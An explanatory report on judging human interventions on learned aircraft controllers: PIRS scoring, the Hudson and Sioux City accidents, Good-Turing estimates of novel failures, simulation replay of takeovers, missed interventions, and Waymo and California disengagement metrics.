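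- **Written procedure.** The crew's checklist or flight manual tells them what to do.

Training coverage is the hardest to establish. Suppose a controller has ten inputs and an engineer divides the range of each into ten bands. That makes 10¹⁰ combinations, so a million training examples can cover at most one in 10,000 of them. Many combinations are physically impossible, but training can still miss some that are possible. For example, training that covered every wind speed and every weight may have left out strong winds at low weight. The engineer therefore has to look for training examples that are close to the recorded situation on all inputs at once, and decide how close they must be.

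The table lists hypothetical interventions on a learned controller that lands an aircraft using a camera. The controller's stated operating conditions allow crosswinds up to 20 knots and exclude icing and major system failures.

| Inside conditions? | In training? | Procedure? | Example | What it suggests about the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It drifts sideways in a 12-knot crosswind | It is weak at a practised task, or the simulated wind was unrealistic |
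| Yes | Yes | No | It pitches up and down after fuel shifts between tanks | It has a similar weakness, and the crew also lack guidance |
| Yes | No | Yes | It continues toward a vehicle on the runway | Its training omitted something that its stated conditions allow |
| Yes | No | No | Glare from a new solar farm misleads its camera | It has a blind spot, and its stated conditions may be too broad |
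| No | Yes | Yes | It attempts a landing in a 25-knot crosswind | It may fly this well; the question is why it was still engaged |
| No | Yes | No | A flap jams at an odd angle, one of many simulated faults | A failure here breaks no promise; a success may justify wider conditions |
| No | No | Yes | Ice builds up on the wings | It, or its monitor, should have handed over sooner |
| No | No | No | The aircraft loses all hydraulic pressure | The event is poor evidence about its permitted job, but shows what a pilot might add |

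The example of the vehicle and the 25-knot crosswind shows why a controller's permitted operating conditions do not establish what its training covered. A developer may permit conditions that the controller was not trained on, which is a defect, or may train it beyond the permitted limits, which is good practice because it leaves a margin when the controller operates at the limit.

### Why the PIRS score cannot separate them

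PIRS scores show whether an intervention followed an existing procedure (odd scores) or was improvised (even scores), which may not match whether the situation was known or unforeseen. Treating the two distinctions as the same would let a test team classify situations with no extra work. Joslin encourages this reading by contrasting events "right out of the book" with uncertain and unforeseeable ones, which he considers the important part of the scale.

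But a procedure can work in a situation that nobody foresaw. Pilots learn a standard way to abandon a landing, and it works equally well for a fog bank, a vehicle or a herd of cows. Some manuals may include a broader procedure, in which the safety pilot disconnects the controller and flies by hand whenever it misbehaves. Almost every takeover would then count as following an existing procedure, and the even scores would nearly disappear.

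Pilots also improvise in familiar situations. If a pilot swaps two steps of a checklist or forgets the checklist, the result is an even score, although somebody must have foreseen the problem to write the checklist.

The invented log could contain both errors. Suppose the developer had simulated thousands of airspeed failures but no vehicles on runways. An engineer who used the scores to judge novelty would then wrongly label the lost airspeed data (a 6) unforeseen and the vehicle on the runway (a 5) known. These are the two events that an engineer would most want to label correctly.

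### The Hudson ditching, 2009

Joslin's two main examples of pilot judgment are the ditching of US Airways Flight 1549 in the Hudson River and the Sioux City crash landing. Both crews were coping with badly damaged aircraft, not correcting a faulty controller. The cases are therefore relevant to what a learned system would have to do without a pilot, but they don't indicate how often it would need one.

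The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, describes the ditching in detail in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). The Airbus A320 hit the birds at about 3,000 feet after leaving LaGuardia and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew ditched about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people survived. Five had serious injuries, though Joslin says there were none.

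Joslin said that neither accident had an explicit emergency procedure, but this is only partly true of the Hudson accident. The crew had a three-part checklist for the failure of both engines, and the first officer already had it out when the captain called for it about 17 seconds after the bird strike. Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet because its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude. It told investigators it had not considered a low-altitude version.

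The checklist soon proved unsuited to the situation. It called for 300 knots to restart the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 after the strike. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a summary of the accident, reports that the crew completed nine of the fifteen steps in the first part and none in the other two parts, which included the instructions for ditching. A separate ditching checklist was for aircraft with at least one engine running. The airline's simulator sessions on double engine failure began at 25,000 feet and always ended with a successful restart. Its pilots never practised a ditching in the simulator.

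The crew improvised mostly by choosing which equipment and settings to use. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator engine in the tail, immediately after the loss of thrust, although the checklist placed that step eleventh. The NTSB (2010) found that this improved the outcome because it secured electrical power and kept the flight computers in the mode that protects against a stall. He also chose a smaller flap setting than the checklist specified, to reduce drag and keep enough energy to slow the descent just above the water.

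In a recommendation letter after the accident, the NTSB (2010) noted that no commercially available engine could identify the type of damage it had. The pilots therefore did not know whether further attempts to restart the engines were worth the time. In Joslin's terms, this made their environment uncertain, whether or not anyone had foreseen the bird strike.

The people who wrote the checklist did not foresee the ditching, but it was probably foreseeable. Between 1990 and 2008, a US database received reports of 108 turbine aircraft with bird damage to two engines, and about 92 percent of reported bird strikes happened below 3,000 feet. Damage to two engines does not always mean losing both, but it was reasonable to anticipate that birds could cause a double engine failure at low altitude.

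After the Hudson ditching, the NTSB (2010) recommended that manufacturers develop a checklist for double engine failure at low altitude. A crew that followed such a checklist exactly would score a 5 on PIRS, while the Hudson crew would score a 6. The checklist would not make a controller any better prepared for the failure if it had never been trained on it.

### The Sioux City crash landing, 1989

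The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) describes an emergency in which the crew had more time but far less control. The DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet when the fan disk of its tail engine broke apart. Debris disabled all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls.

The crew started with the checklist for shutting down an engine. While they were working through it, the flight engineer saw that hydraulic pressure and quantity were at zero. The aircraft was already in a descending right turn that the first officer could not stop. The captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level. The crew then tried the emergency generator that powers a backup hydraulic pump, but this made no difference because there was no fluid left.

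There was no checklist for flying without any hydraulics, according to the pilots' newsletter Lessons From The Flight Deck. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. An off-duty instructor worked the throttles, one in each hand, because equal settings would not hold the aircraft straight. Even on this flight, though, the crew used a standard backup procedure to extend the landing gear. A single PIRS score for the whole flight would not show which tasks had a procedure and which were improvised, so a test team would do better to ask about procedures separately for each task.

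Forty-four minutes after the engine failed, the aircraft reached a closed runway at about 215 knots, descending at 1,620 feet per minute. The right wing dropped just before touchdown, and the aircraft broke up and burned. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died, including one who died a month later and was counted by the NTSB among the injured.

Sources disagree about whether this was unforeseeable. The NTSB concluded that the debris exceeded the protection built into the hydraulic system, which implies that the designers had foreseen some debris, but less of it. The aviation writer James Albright goes further in *United Airlines 232* and blames the FAA's approach to certification, because he argues that an engine failure should never have led to the loss of all three systems. If he is right, Joslin's clearest example of an unforeseeable situation was foreseeable, and the certification rules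 failed to guard against it.

### Can a controller handle what it has not met?

Joslin draws a general lesson from the two accidents. Neither had happened before, he said, "so the AI wouldn't have learned it yet". He asked what happens the first five, six or seven times, before the system has learned. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Aircraft will meet situations that had not occurred when the controller was trained.
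2. A controller has learned only the situations it has met.
3. It cannot handle a situation it has not learned.
4. A human pilot often can, by using judgment and creativity.

He concludes that aircraft still need people for such situations.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because a controller can practise an event that has never happened if someone thinks to simulate it. After the ditching, the NTSB had pilots fly the same loss of thrust in a simulator, and a developer could have trained a controller on it years earlier. Joslin's argument therefore has to be about situations that nobody thought to simulate, and the Hudson accident is a weaker example of these than Sioux City.

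The argument then depends on what "met" means. A controller almost never receives exactly the same inputs in flight as in training, so it could not fly if it could handle only identical situations. A trained network produces sensible commands for inputs that fall between its training examples because similar inputs usually lead to similar outputs. Developers encourage this by randomly varying the simulated wind, weight and sensor errors, so that the real aircraft is more likely to resemble something in training. Acting well on new inputs is called *generalisation*, and it is the main objection to Joslin's third premise.

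The objection makes it easy to overlook the limits of generalisation. A controller trained in winds of 10 and 20 knots will probably manage 15, but its training does not guarantee how it will behave at 40. It may also lack the outputs it needs. The network in the X-62A simulation described earlier had a single throttle output. On a two-engined aircraft, a controller like that could not steer by thrust as the Sioux City crew did, however well it generalised, because it could not command the engines separately. Joslin's premise is most convincing in cases like this, where the solution requires an action that the designers did not give the controller.

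There is little direct evidence on either side. Joslin's 2025 article and 2026 talk rely on cases and do not test a controller on unfamiliar situations. In the talk, he added the example of an automated car that detects that a ball has rolled clear of the road, while a human driver expects a child to follow it. This illustrates the worry well, but he did not present it as a recorded failure. Robohub's *Identifying artificial intelligence blind spots* describes a method for predicting such failures. A person watches a simulator-trained system at work and gives feedback when it makes a mistake or is about to. A second model then uses this feedback to predict where the system is likely to go wrong. The researchers tested the method on video games with a simulated human. Their results support the idea of mapping blind spots from human corrections, but do not show how many blind spots an aircraft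 controller has.

The NASA F-15 flights described earlier did have some success with structural damage, but the network was still learning in flight, so they do not show that a frozen controller would cope. Joslin's question also applies to a controller that learns in operation, since it too has to get through its first encounter with an unforeseen situation.

The fourth premise needs as much scrutiny as the third, because pilots, too, perform less well at things they haven't practised. In the NTSB's simulator, pilots tried to ditch at a descent angle of half a degree, the value used in certification. In 11 of the 12 usable runs they came down at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees, and the real flight came down at 3.4. The NTSB also concluded that a low-altitude checklist would have been easier for the crew to complete.

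In other simulator tests, pilots who turned back toward an airport immediately after losing thrust landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable runs. In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened, and did not reach the runway. A controller that recognised the failure at once might still have been able to turn back when the crew no longer could. It would also have needed to recognise the seven cases in which turning back would have led to a crash in one of the most densely populated areas in the country. The NTSB judged that the captain's decision to land on the river offered the best chance of survival.

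It is hard to dispute a more modest version of Joslin's argument, that a controller's good record in familiar situations is weak evidence about its behaviour in unfamiliar ones. The developer therefore has to measure its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. One way is to leave a type of failure out of training and then test the controller on it in simulation. For example, a developer could train the controller on all single-engine failures and then fail both engines at 3,000 feet. Repeating this with other types of failure would show roughly how well the controller handles failures it wasn't trained on, at least those that somebody could think of.

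### Estimating the chance of a new kind

A log of interventions gives some indication of how many kinds of problem the team has yet to see, which no list of hazards can show. If the same few problems keep recurring, the team has probably seen most of those that this kind of flying will produce, but if many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably more to come.

The Good-Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, turns this into a number:

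chance that the next intervention is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

N is the number of interventions and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The invented log has twelve interventions of five kinds. Slow taxiing, rising speed and crosswind drift recur, and the vehicle on the runway and the lost airspeed data appear once each. The estimate, N₁/N, is 2/12, or about 17 percent.

The method works by comparing each intervention in the log with the other eleven to see whether it would have been new. A crosswind drift would not have been, because four others remain, but the vehicle would. Two of the twelve interventions would have been new, and the estimate is based on the assumption that the next one has about the same chance, two in twelve, of being new.

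If kind k makes up a share pₖ of all interventions, the average value of N₁/N is Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᴺ⁻¹, and the average chance that the next event is new is Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᴺ. Each term in the second sum has one extra factor of (1 − pₖ), so N₁/N slightly overestimates the chance on average, by an amount that shrinks as the log grows.

The 17 percent is the estimated chance that the next intervention will be of a new kind. In the invented log, pilots intervened on 12 of 200 flights, so the chance that the next flight will include a new kind of intervention is about 12/200 × 2/12, or 1 percent.

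With only twelve events, the figure is very rough. If the vehicle had not strayed onto the runway, the estimate would have been 1/11, or 9 percent. If one more event of a new kind had occurred, it would have been 3/13, or 23 percent.

The formula also assumes that interventions are independent and that their causes stay the same. If all five crosswind drifts happened on one gusty day, they would be closer to one event than five, and counting them once would give 3/8, or 38 percent. Retraining the controller halfway through the log changes which problems occur, so each version needs its own count. Test flights also differ from ordinary service. Joslin points out that flight testers fly "canned scenarios", which they plan in detail for safety. An estimate from such flights applies to similar flights and probably understates the surprises that airline weather and traffic would bring.

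The result depends even more on how the evaluator divides events into kinds:

| How the twelve invented events are grouped | Kinds seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three broad kinds: ground events (4), speed problems (3), landing drift (5) | 0 | 0% |
| The five kinds in the log | 2 | 17% |
| As in the log, but with each crosswind drift separate because runway and wind differed | 7 | 58% |
| Every event separate | 12 | 100% |

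Depending on how broadly the categories are defined, the same flights can therefore support any conclusion from no surprises remaining to every event being a surprise. A team that wants to finish testing has a motive to choose broad categories. The best protection is to write down the categories before the flights begin and base them on something that matters to engineers, such as whether the same change to the controller would probably fix every event in a group. Someone who doesn't know the running estimate should then assign events to the categories.

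The developer may have foreseen a kind of situation that is new to the log. Lost airspeed data appeared only once in the invented log, but the controller might have been trained on it thousands of times. An evaluator therefore has to check each new kind against the operating conditions, the training data and the manual before calling it unforeseen. The estimate also leaves out situations where the pilot should have intervened but did not, and it does not show how dangerous the next new kind will be. Both kinds seen only once in the invented log were emergencies.

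## Deciding whether an intervention was needed

Pilots are sometimes wrong to take over. For example, a safety pilot might take control just before touchdown from a controller that was about to level off correctly, and cause a hard landing. In Defense Acquisition, Joslin requires evaluators to validate every intervention, because an inappropriate one reduces safety margins. Until they do, an intervention count depends on both how well the controller flies and how readily its pilots take over.

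### Four outcomes

Joslin's check applies only to interventions that pilots made. An evaluator also has to find the occasions when a pilot should have acted and did not, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | Margins would have been lost without a person | Margins would have held without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intervened | Needed intervention | Unneeded intervention |
| Nobody intervened | Missed intervention | Rightly no intervention |

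Joslin's wording covers interventions that maintained safety margins and those that reduced them, but many fit neither description. A pilot who takes over needlessly in calm air at 10,000 feet usually does no harm. Another pilot may take over for a good reason but handle the aircraft badly and make the situation worse. It is better to record separately whether an intervention was needed and whether it helped.

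An unneeded intervention can still be a good decision, because the pilot has to act before knowing how things will turn out. Suppose an unneeded takeover costs c (perhaps a repeated test point), a missed one costs M, and the pilot thinks there is a probability p that the aircraft will lose its margins. Waiting costs pM on average, so the pilot should take over when:

p > c / M

If a missed intervention is 100 times as bad as an unneeded one, the pilot should take over whenever the chance of trouble is above 1 percent. Of the takeovers made at that threshold, 99 in 100 will be unneeded. The risk of taking over raises the threshold somewhat, but a careful safety pilot will still make many unneeded interventions. If the test team criticises pilots for these, the pilots will learn to wait longer before intervening.

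### How replay works

Nobody can fly the same ten seconds twice, so evaluators use replay, which has five steps:

1. Set the simulator to the aircraft's recorded state just before the takeover, including its position, attitude, speed, weight, control-surface positions and any faults. If the airspeed sensor had failed, it has to stay failed.
2. Remove the pilot's inputs and leave the controller engaged.
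3. Run the software version that was flying at the time. A later version would only show whether a fix works.
4. Repeat the run many times with slightly different wind and sensor noise, because no recording contains the gusts that the aircraft would have met next.
5. Count the runs in which the aircraft breaches a limit, and report them as a share of all runs.

Suppose a pilot takes over from a controller that is drifting sideways on landing, and the team's limit is five metres from the runway edge. If the aircraft crosses that limit in 610 of 1,000 runs, the result is 61 percent. Because "needed" is a yes-or-no label, the team also has to choose a cut-off, such as 10 percent, above which an intervention counts as needed. The cut-off should be lower where a breach could kill someone. The team should fix both the limit and the cut-off before seeing any results, because a developer could otherwise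 make interventions look unneeded by moving either one.

Two checks can show whether a replay is worth running. The team can feed the controller its recorded inputs from the seconds before the takeover and compare its commands with the recorded ones. A deterministic network should reproduce them almost exactly, and if it doesn't, the team probably has the wrong version or an incomplete record. The team can also simulate the flight after the takeover using the pilot's recorded inputs and compare the result with the path the real aircraft flew. If the two don't match, the simulator can't be trusted to predict what would have happened without the takeover.

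### Where replay can mislead

Repeating the run 1,000 times reduces the effect of chance, but every run shares the simulator's errors. If the simulated tyres grip a wet runway too well, all 1,000 runs will show the aircraft braking and steering better than it really would.

Simulator errors are a particular problem when judging interventions on learned controllers, because developers often train these controllers in simulation. A controller may drift on a real runway because real crosswinds behave differently from the simulated ones it trained in. If the team replays the event in the training simulator, the drift disappears and the pilot's intervention looks unneeded. The team should use a different simulator, or at least one corrected with data from that flight.

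A replay also needs sensor readings from a path the aircraft never flew. Engineers can calculate an airspeed or an altitude for that path fairly easily. For a controller that uses a camera to land, they also have to generate the images, and the network may respond differently to artificial images than to real ones.

Other people's reactions are even harder to simulate. Suppose a pilot turns away from an approaching aircraft. The recording shows the other aircraft flying straight on, but its pilot might have turned if the first pilot hadn't. A replay that removes the first pilot's turn but keeps the other aircraft on its recorded path may therefore show a collision that the other pilot would have avoided.

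### Waymo's simulated collisions

The self-driving car company Waymo has dealt with this last problem on roads. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. After a disengagement, engineers started a simulation from the car's recorded position and motion, gave the software the recorded sensor data, and checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user.

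An overlap in the simulation did not necessarily mean there would have been a collision. In one hypothetical example, the software starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and drives on, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car does slow down, and the car behind appears to drive through it. Whenever the engineers found an overlap like this, they replaced the other road user's recorded path with one from a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

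They used the software version from the time of each disengagement. A newer version would have given misleading results, because developers had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve it.

In simulation, 29 disengagements led to contact and more than 99.9 percent did not. If both figures cover the same miles, there were more than 29,000 disengagements. The 99.9 percent figure does not measure how many of them were unneeded. Schwall and colleagues count every exit from automated mode as a disengagement, and only a tiny fraction were for safety reasons. Contact is also a much stricter test than a lost safety margin. A car that would have missed a cyclist by ten centimetres counts as no contact, though most people would say the operator was right to act.

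The outcome of a simulation can also depend on a single assumption about another driver. In one case, a car was travelling the wrong way in the Waymo car's lane. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The engineers had assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not react. That is reasonable for someone driving on the wrong side of the road late at night, but an alert driver might have avoided the crash. Because the models produced only one response to each situation, the result for each intervention was either a collision or no collision. With a range of responses, the engineers could have calculated the share that ended in a collision. Schwall and colleagues suggest using probabilities as a possible improvement. They accept that some simulated collisions might not have happened on the road, and that some that would have happened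 might be missing from the results.

Waymo uses closed-course tests to check the assumptions in its simulations, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). A flight test team could do the same at a safe altitude by treating an imaginary line in the air as the runway edge and letting the controller continue through a drift.

### The closest work in aviation

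Nobody appears to have published replays of recorded interventions on a learned flight controller. The closest study, *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026), is entirely simulated. The researchers trained networks to steer a drone through traffic to a destination. They ran each test flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with the network in control throughout and once with something else briefly taking over. The substitutes ranged from a simple avoidance rule to one that steered toward the nearest aircraft. With hundreds of these pairs, the researchers could attribute differences between the paired flights to the override.

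Overrides made collisions more likely after the network regained control. These networks had a memory, a running summary of earlier sensor readings that helped them keep track of traffic their sensors no longer detected. During an override, the memory kept updating from manoeuvres the network had not chosen, which affected its later decisions. Conrad and colleagues then designed networks that also receive a signal showing when they have been overridden. The best of these had 74 percent fewer collisions after an override than the standard design.

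An intervention can remove one danger and contribute to another a minute later, which supports Joslin's warning that interventions can reduce safety margins. The effect would probably differ in size with real safety pilots, because the simulated drone flew at constant speed in two dimensions and some of the overrides were meant to be harmful. Evaluators should still keep checking the flight after the pilot hands control back.

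The study also shows that restoring an aircraft's position and speed may not be enough for a replay. A controller with frozen weights can still have a memory that changes throughout the flight, and the replay has to start with what that memory held at that point in the flight. This problem does not arise for a network that computes each command from the current readings alone.

Real flights of a learned controller show how hard it is to judge an intervention without a proper replay. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, tested a network that flew a small fixed-wing drone at a virtual target, a fixed point in the air. In two of six runs, the pilot switched the network off just before the drone reached the target. Onboard video showed that the drone passed through it anyway, without any stick input from the pilot.

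These two interventions look unneeded, but the video isn't enough to be sure. In the three runs that the network completed successfully, it turned aggressively right after passing the target to get it back in view. The interventions may have been needed if the pilot switched the network off to prevent that turn, but van Hamersveld and colleagues do not give the pilot's reason. In the remaining run, the drone turned away about 70 metres short of the target. They suspected a bad estimate of the target's position but could not confirm it because they had not logged the estimate on that flight. They also could not have replayed the run without the estimate, which was one of the network's inputs.

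### Why pilots take over from software that is working

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what makes test pilots take over. It reviews about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023 by Ribbit, a Toronto company that develops self-flying cargo aircraft. Ribbit had fitted a two-seat Challenger 2 light aircraft with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. A safety pilot on board could disengage the software, and in other tests a remote pilot supervised from the ground.

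After the campaign, the study's two test pilots and three test engineers watched synchronised cockpit video, flight displays and graphs of the aircraft's behaviour. They then rated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software at each moment and how much trust the situation had demanded. Wang and colleagues call the second rating the trust threshold. A person intervenes when the threshold rises above their trust.

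Taxiing was the least risky phase and required little trust in the software, yet pilots sometimes taxied by hand when the day's test was about something else. The software accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would, which engineers saw as working as designed but pilots found too slow. An intervention log could easily record the pilots' impatience as a weakness in the controller.

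During take-off the threshold rose steadily, and the pilot kept a hand over the disengage switch. Just after lift-off, any sudden nose-down movement, even an objectively safe one, reduced the pilot's trust. The threshold was highest on landing. In cruise, the software always held its path more precisely than the pilot and gave a smoother ride, and trust gradually grew. But when a test required deliberately rocking the aircraft to measure its response, pilots tolerated larger and faster movements when they were flying it themselves, even though they knew the software had finer control.

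A team that compares phases of flight could therefore find more interventions near the ground even if the controller flew equally well everywhere. Joslin's rule for take-off and landing would make this worse, because a takeover would score at least a 5 even if the pilot was just nervous and the controller was sound.

The Ribbit study is good evidence that these motives exist, but it gives no counts of interventions, so it can't show how common they are. Its five participants had conducted the tests themselves, most of the authors worked for Ribbit, and nobody recorded trust during the tests. The participants used the number and timing of disengagements to judge how much they had trusted the software, so their ratings can't independently explain why they disengaged it. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the software was learned, so the results may be about conventional automation.

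### Interventions that nobody makes

A missed intervention leaves no entry in an intervention log, so the team has to search the recordings of apparently uneventful flights. It can first look for moments when the aircraft crossed or came close to a limit. It should then simulate a takeover at each of those moments, with a realistic delay, to see whether the pilot could have helped. In eight of the 18 real contacts in Waymo's data, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo car from behind, and an operator could have done little about those.

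The delay matters because the person has to do several things in turn:

time to notice + time to decide + time to transfer control + time to recover ≤ time available

For example, an aircraft drifting sideways at 2 metres per second, 15 metres from the edge of the runway, will reach the edge in 7.5 seconds. If recovery takes 3 seconds and switching to manual control takes half a second, a safety pilot has 4 seconds to notice the problem and decide to intervene. A one-second delay in each direction on the radio link leaves a remote operator 2 seconds. Keeping a hand over the switch, as the Ribbit pilots did, shortens only the time it takes to switch. Noticing and deciding can take much longer in an unfamiliar emergency such as the one over the Hudson.

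*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six pilots from the drone delivery company Wing in hour-long simulations. Each pilot supervised about 30 drones in one session and up to 96 in a second. The drones flew themselves, and the pilots' main decision was whether to pause deliveries. The pilots' workload, estimated from body sensors, stayed in the normal range throughout, and the pilots felt underloaded.

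Near the end of each session, the weather report changed to conditions in which the pilots should have paused deliveries. In the sessions with fewer drones, four of the six pilots still hadn't paused them about two minutes later. After more than five minutes, the researchers asked whether the pilots expected a change in operations, and three still answered incorrectly. Several pilots probably didn't see the new weather, since too much work can't explain these results and the update appeared as a line of text on a slide, without an alarm.

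Adams and colleagues report that the pilots' awareness was very good, with over 92 percent correct answers in every condition. But easy questions raised that average, and most of the errors came in the weather task, the only one that required the pilots to act. Twelve of the 18 questions in each session asked whether the pilot expected to change something soon. For ten of those the expected answer was no, so a pilot who ignored the screens and always said no would have got them right. The other two were about the weather.

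The study also concludes that larger numbers of drones do not harm performance. Pilots responded better to the weather in the session with more drones, but that session always came second, after they had experienced one weather change. Adams and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning. Because the study had six pilots and a fixed session order, the effect of the extra drones is still unclear.

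People may also miss failures because the automation usually works. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 non-pilots identify ships in a flight simulator while an automated pilot flew. In one mode, participants had to steer around armed ships themselves. In the other, the automated pilot avoided the ships, but its avoidance function occasionally failed without warning and the aircraft flew into their range. Participants who did not reroute the aircraft in time took damage, which Agbeyibor and colleagues attribute to overreliance.

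When there were many ships, 70.3 percent of participants correctly answered a question about the situation in the first mode, compared with 44.4 percent in the second. The drop fits the explanation, but each figure comes from a single question, and the two questions were different. Counting red targets may be easier than remembering which quarter of the map was emptiest. Participants looked at the control screen as much in one mode as in the other, so cockpit footage of a safety pilot watching the display is weak evidence that the pilot would notice a failure.

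Both studies suggest that people miss things even under a normal workload and while looking at the right screen, so a test team should assume that its log is missing some interventions until it has searched the recordings. Neither study involved a learned flight controller or a safety pilot on board, who is personally at risk and can feel the aircraft move.

### The invented log after replay

Suppose the team replays all 12 interventions in the invented log with a cut-off of 10 percent, and gets these equally invented results:

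| Event (invented log) | Interventions | Share of runs that breach the limit | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow taxiing | 3 | 0% for each | 0 |
| Rising speed in descent | 2 | 88%, 100% | 2 |
| Crosswind drift on landing | 5 | 3%, 24%, 61%, 78%, 95% | 4 |
| Vehicle on the runway | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Lost airspeed data in the climb | 1 | 72% | 1 |
| Total | 12 | | 8 |

The three taxi interventions were unneeded because the pilots, like Ribbit's, were only saving time. A strict definition would have kept these interventions out of the log. In one of the crosswind landings, the controller was already correcting the drift when the pilot took over. The result for the vehicle on the runway assumes that its driver would not have moved. If the driver had moved out of the way in half the runs, the share would fall to 50 percent, still well above the cut-off.

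The team then searches the 188 flights without an intervention and finds nine on which the aircraft came close to a limit or crossed it. They replay each flight from just before that moment with varied wind to estimate the chance of a breach. It is below 1 percent for seven of the flights, but 81 and 35 percent for the other two, both crosswind landings. On the first, the aircraft crossed the limit and nobody reacted. On the second, it stayed just inside, but a pilot who knew there was a 35 percent chance of a breach would have taken over. Simulated takeovers show that a pilot could have prevented a breach in both cases, so the team records two missed interventions.

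The controller therefore failed on ten of the 200 flights, meaning that it needed a person to keep it within limits. Pilots intervened on eight of those flights and missed the other two. They also intervened unnecessarily on four flights and correctly left the controller alone on the remaining 186.

The corrected total is close to the original 12, but the list has changed considerably. Slow taxiing is no longer on it, and crosswind landings now account for six of the 10 failures, compared with five of 12 in the original log. The two missed interventions have no PIRS score, so a team that ranked its problems by score alone would leave them out.

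The total also depends on the cut-off. At 50 percent, one more crosswind intervention counts as unneeded and one missed intervention no longer counts, which leaves eight failures. At 2 percent, all five crosswind interventions count as needed, which gives 11 failures. Anyone who reports the ten failures should also report the 10 percent cut-off and the share for each event, so that others can apply their own cut-off.

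## What intervention rates and flights without intervention show

An intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by exposure. In the invented log, pilots intervened on 12 of 200 flights, or 6 percent. After replay and a search for missed interventions, the controller's failures came to 10, or 5 percent. Rates like these are hard to compare because they depend heavily on what the team counts and how hard the flying was. A record with no interventions is even harder to interpret, and officials have claimed such a record for the best-known flights of a learned controller.

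### Hours per disengagement

Colonel Dan Javorsek, who directed US operational testing of the F-35, proposed in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022) that the Air Force rate aircraft by *hours per disengagement*. He adapted the measure from self-driving car companies, which judge their progress by dividing the miles their software drives under human supervision by the number of disengagements.

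Javorsek was mainly worried about the amount of testing. By his account, car companies had spent 20 years moving from partial to full automation, with thousands of vehicles covering hundreds of millions of miles. The Air Force was attempting the same step in air combat with very few flight hours and one aircraft, the X-62A, which two L-39 jets were due to join. He proposed turning whole squadrons of crewed aircraft into test aircraft, so that pilots could supervise the software for thousands of hours. They would start with functions that only assist the pilot, such as automatic ground collision avoidance.

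The proposal would produce far more exposure, under more varied conditions, than a single test aircraft can. But the briefing contains no flight data, and the measure has several problems that more data would not solve.

Flight hours are often the wrong unit for intervention rates. If each of the 200 flights in the invented log lasted one hour, there was one intervention every 16.7 hours. Adding an hour of uneventful cruise to every flight would double that interval to 33.3 hours without making the controller any better at landing. Six of its ten failures happened on landing, so failures per landing would be more informative.

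The word "disengagement" also covers planned switch-offs and safety trips. If an engineer switches the controller off after every test point, hours per disengagement mostly measures how long the test points are. If nobody disengages the controller, the measure is infinite no matter how many flights the team has made.

Javorsek's slides cite a warning from a 2016 report by the research organisation RAND that miles alone are not enough. California's experience with the equivalent measure for road vehicles supports this warning.

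### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year. The last reports covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, counted switching out of autonomous mode as a disengagement only if the technology had failed or safe operation required it. Yet California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the same duty as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Two companies with equally good cars could therefore have reported very different numbers, depending on how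 they read the rule. The department warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

The reports also measured exposure incompletely, because they left out simulation, private roads, driving in other states and all driving under deployment permits. A company that moved its most mature software into commercial service could take those miles out of its reports. The remaining miles would come mostly from newer software and harder places, so the company's reported rate could get worse even while its cars improved.

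California dropped the reports in April 2026 because the department thought they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Stakeholders had asked for the change, partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine events. The criticism is sound, as Waymo's many routine disengagements in 2019 suggest, even though a narrower requirement also suits the companies that have to report.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the replacement measures, and California DMV's *Order to Adopt* gives the detailed rules. These are the main ones for judging how well the software drives:

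| Measure | What companies report | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers by a test driver after a malfunction that stops the system driving reliably | Bad decisions by software that has not malfunctioned |
| Immobilisations | Driverless vehicles that stop in a traffic lane and need manual help | Dangerous driving that does not end in a stop |
| Hard braking | Drops in speed of at least 3 m/s, with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Cases where the car should have braked and did not |
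| Mileage | Miles driven in autonomous mode each month | How difficult those miles were |

The mileage and braking reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day of adoption.

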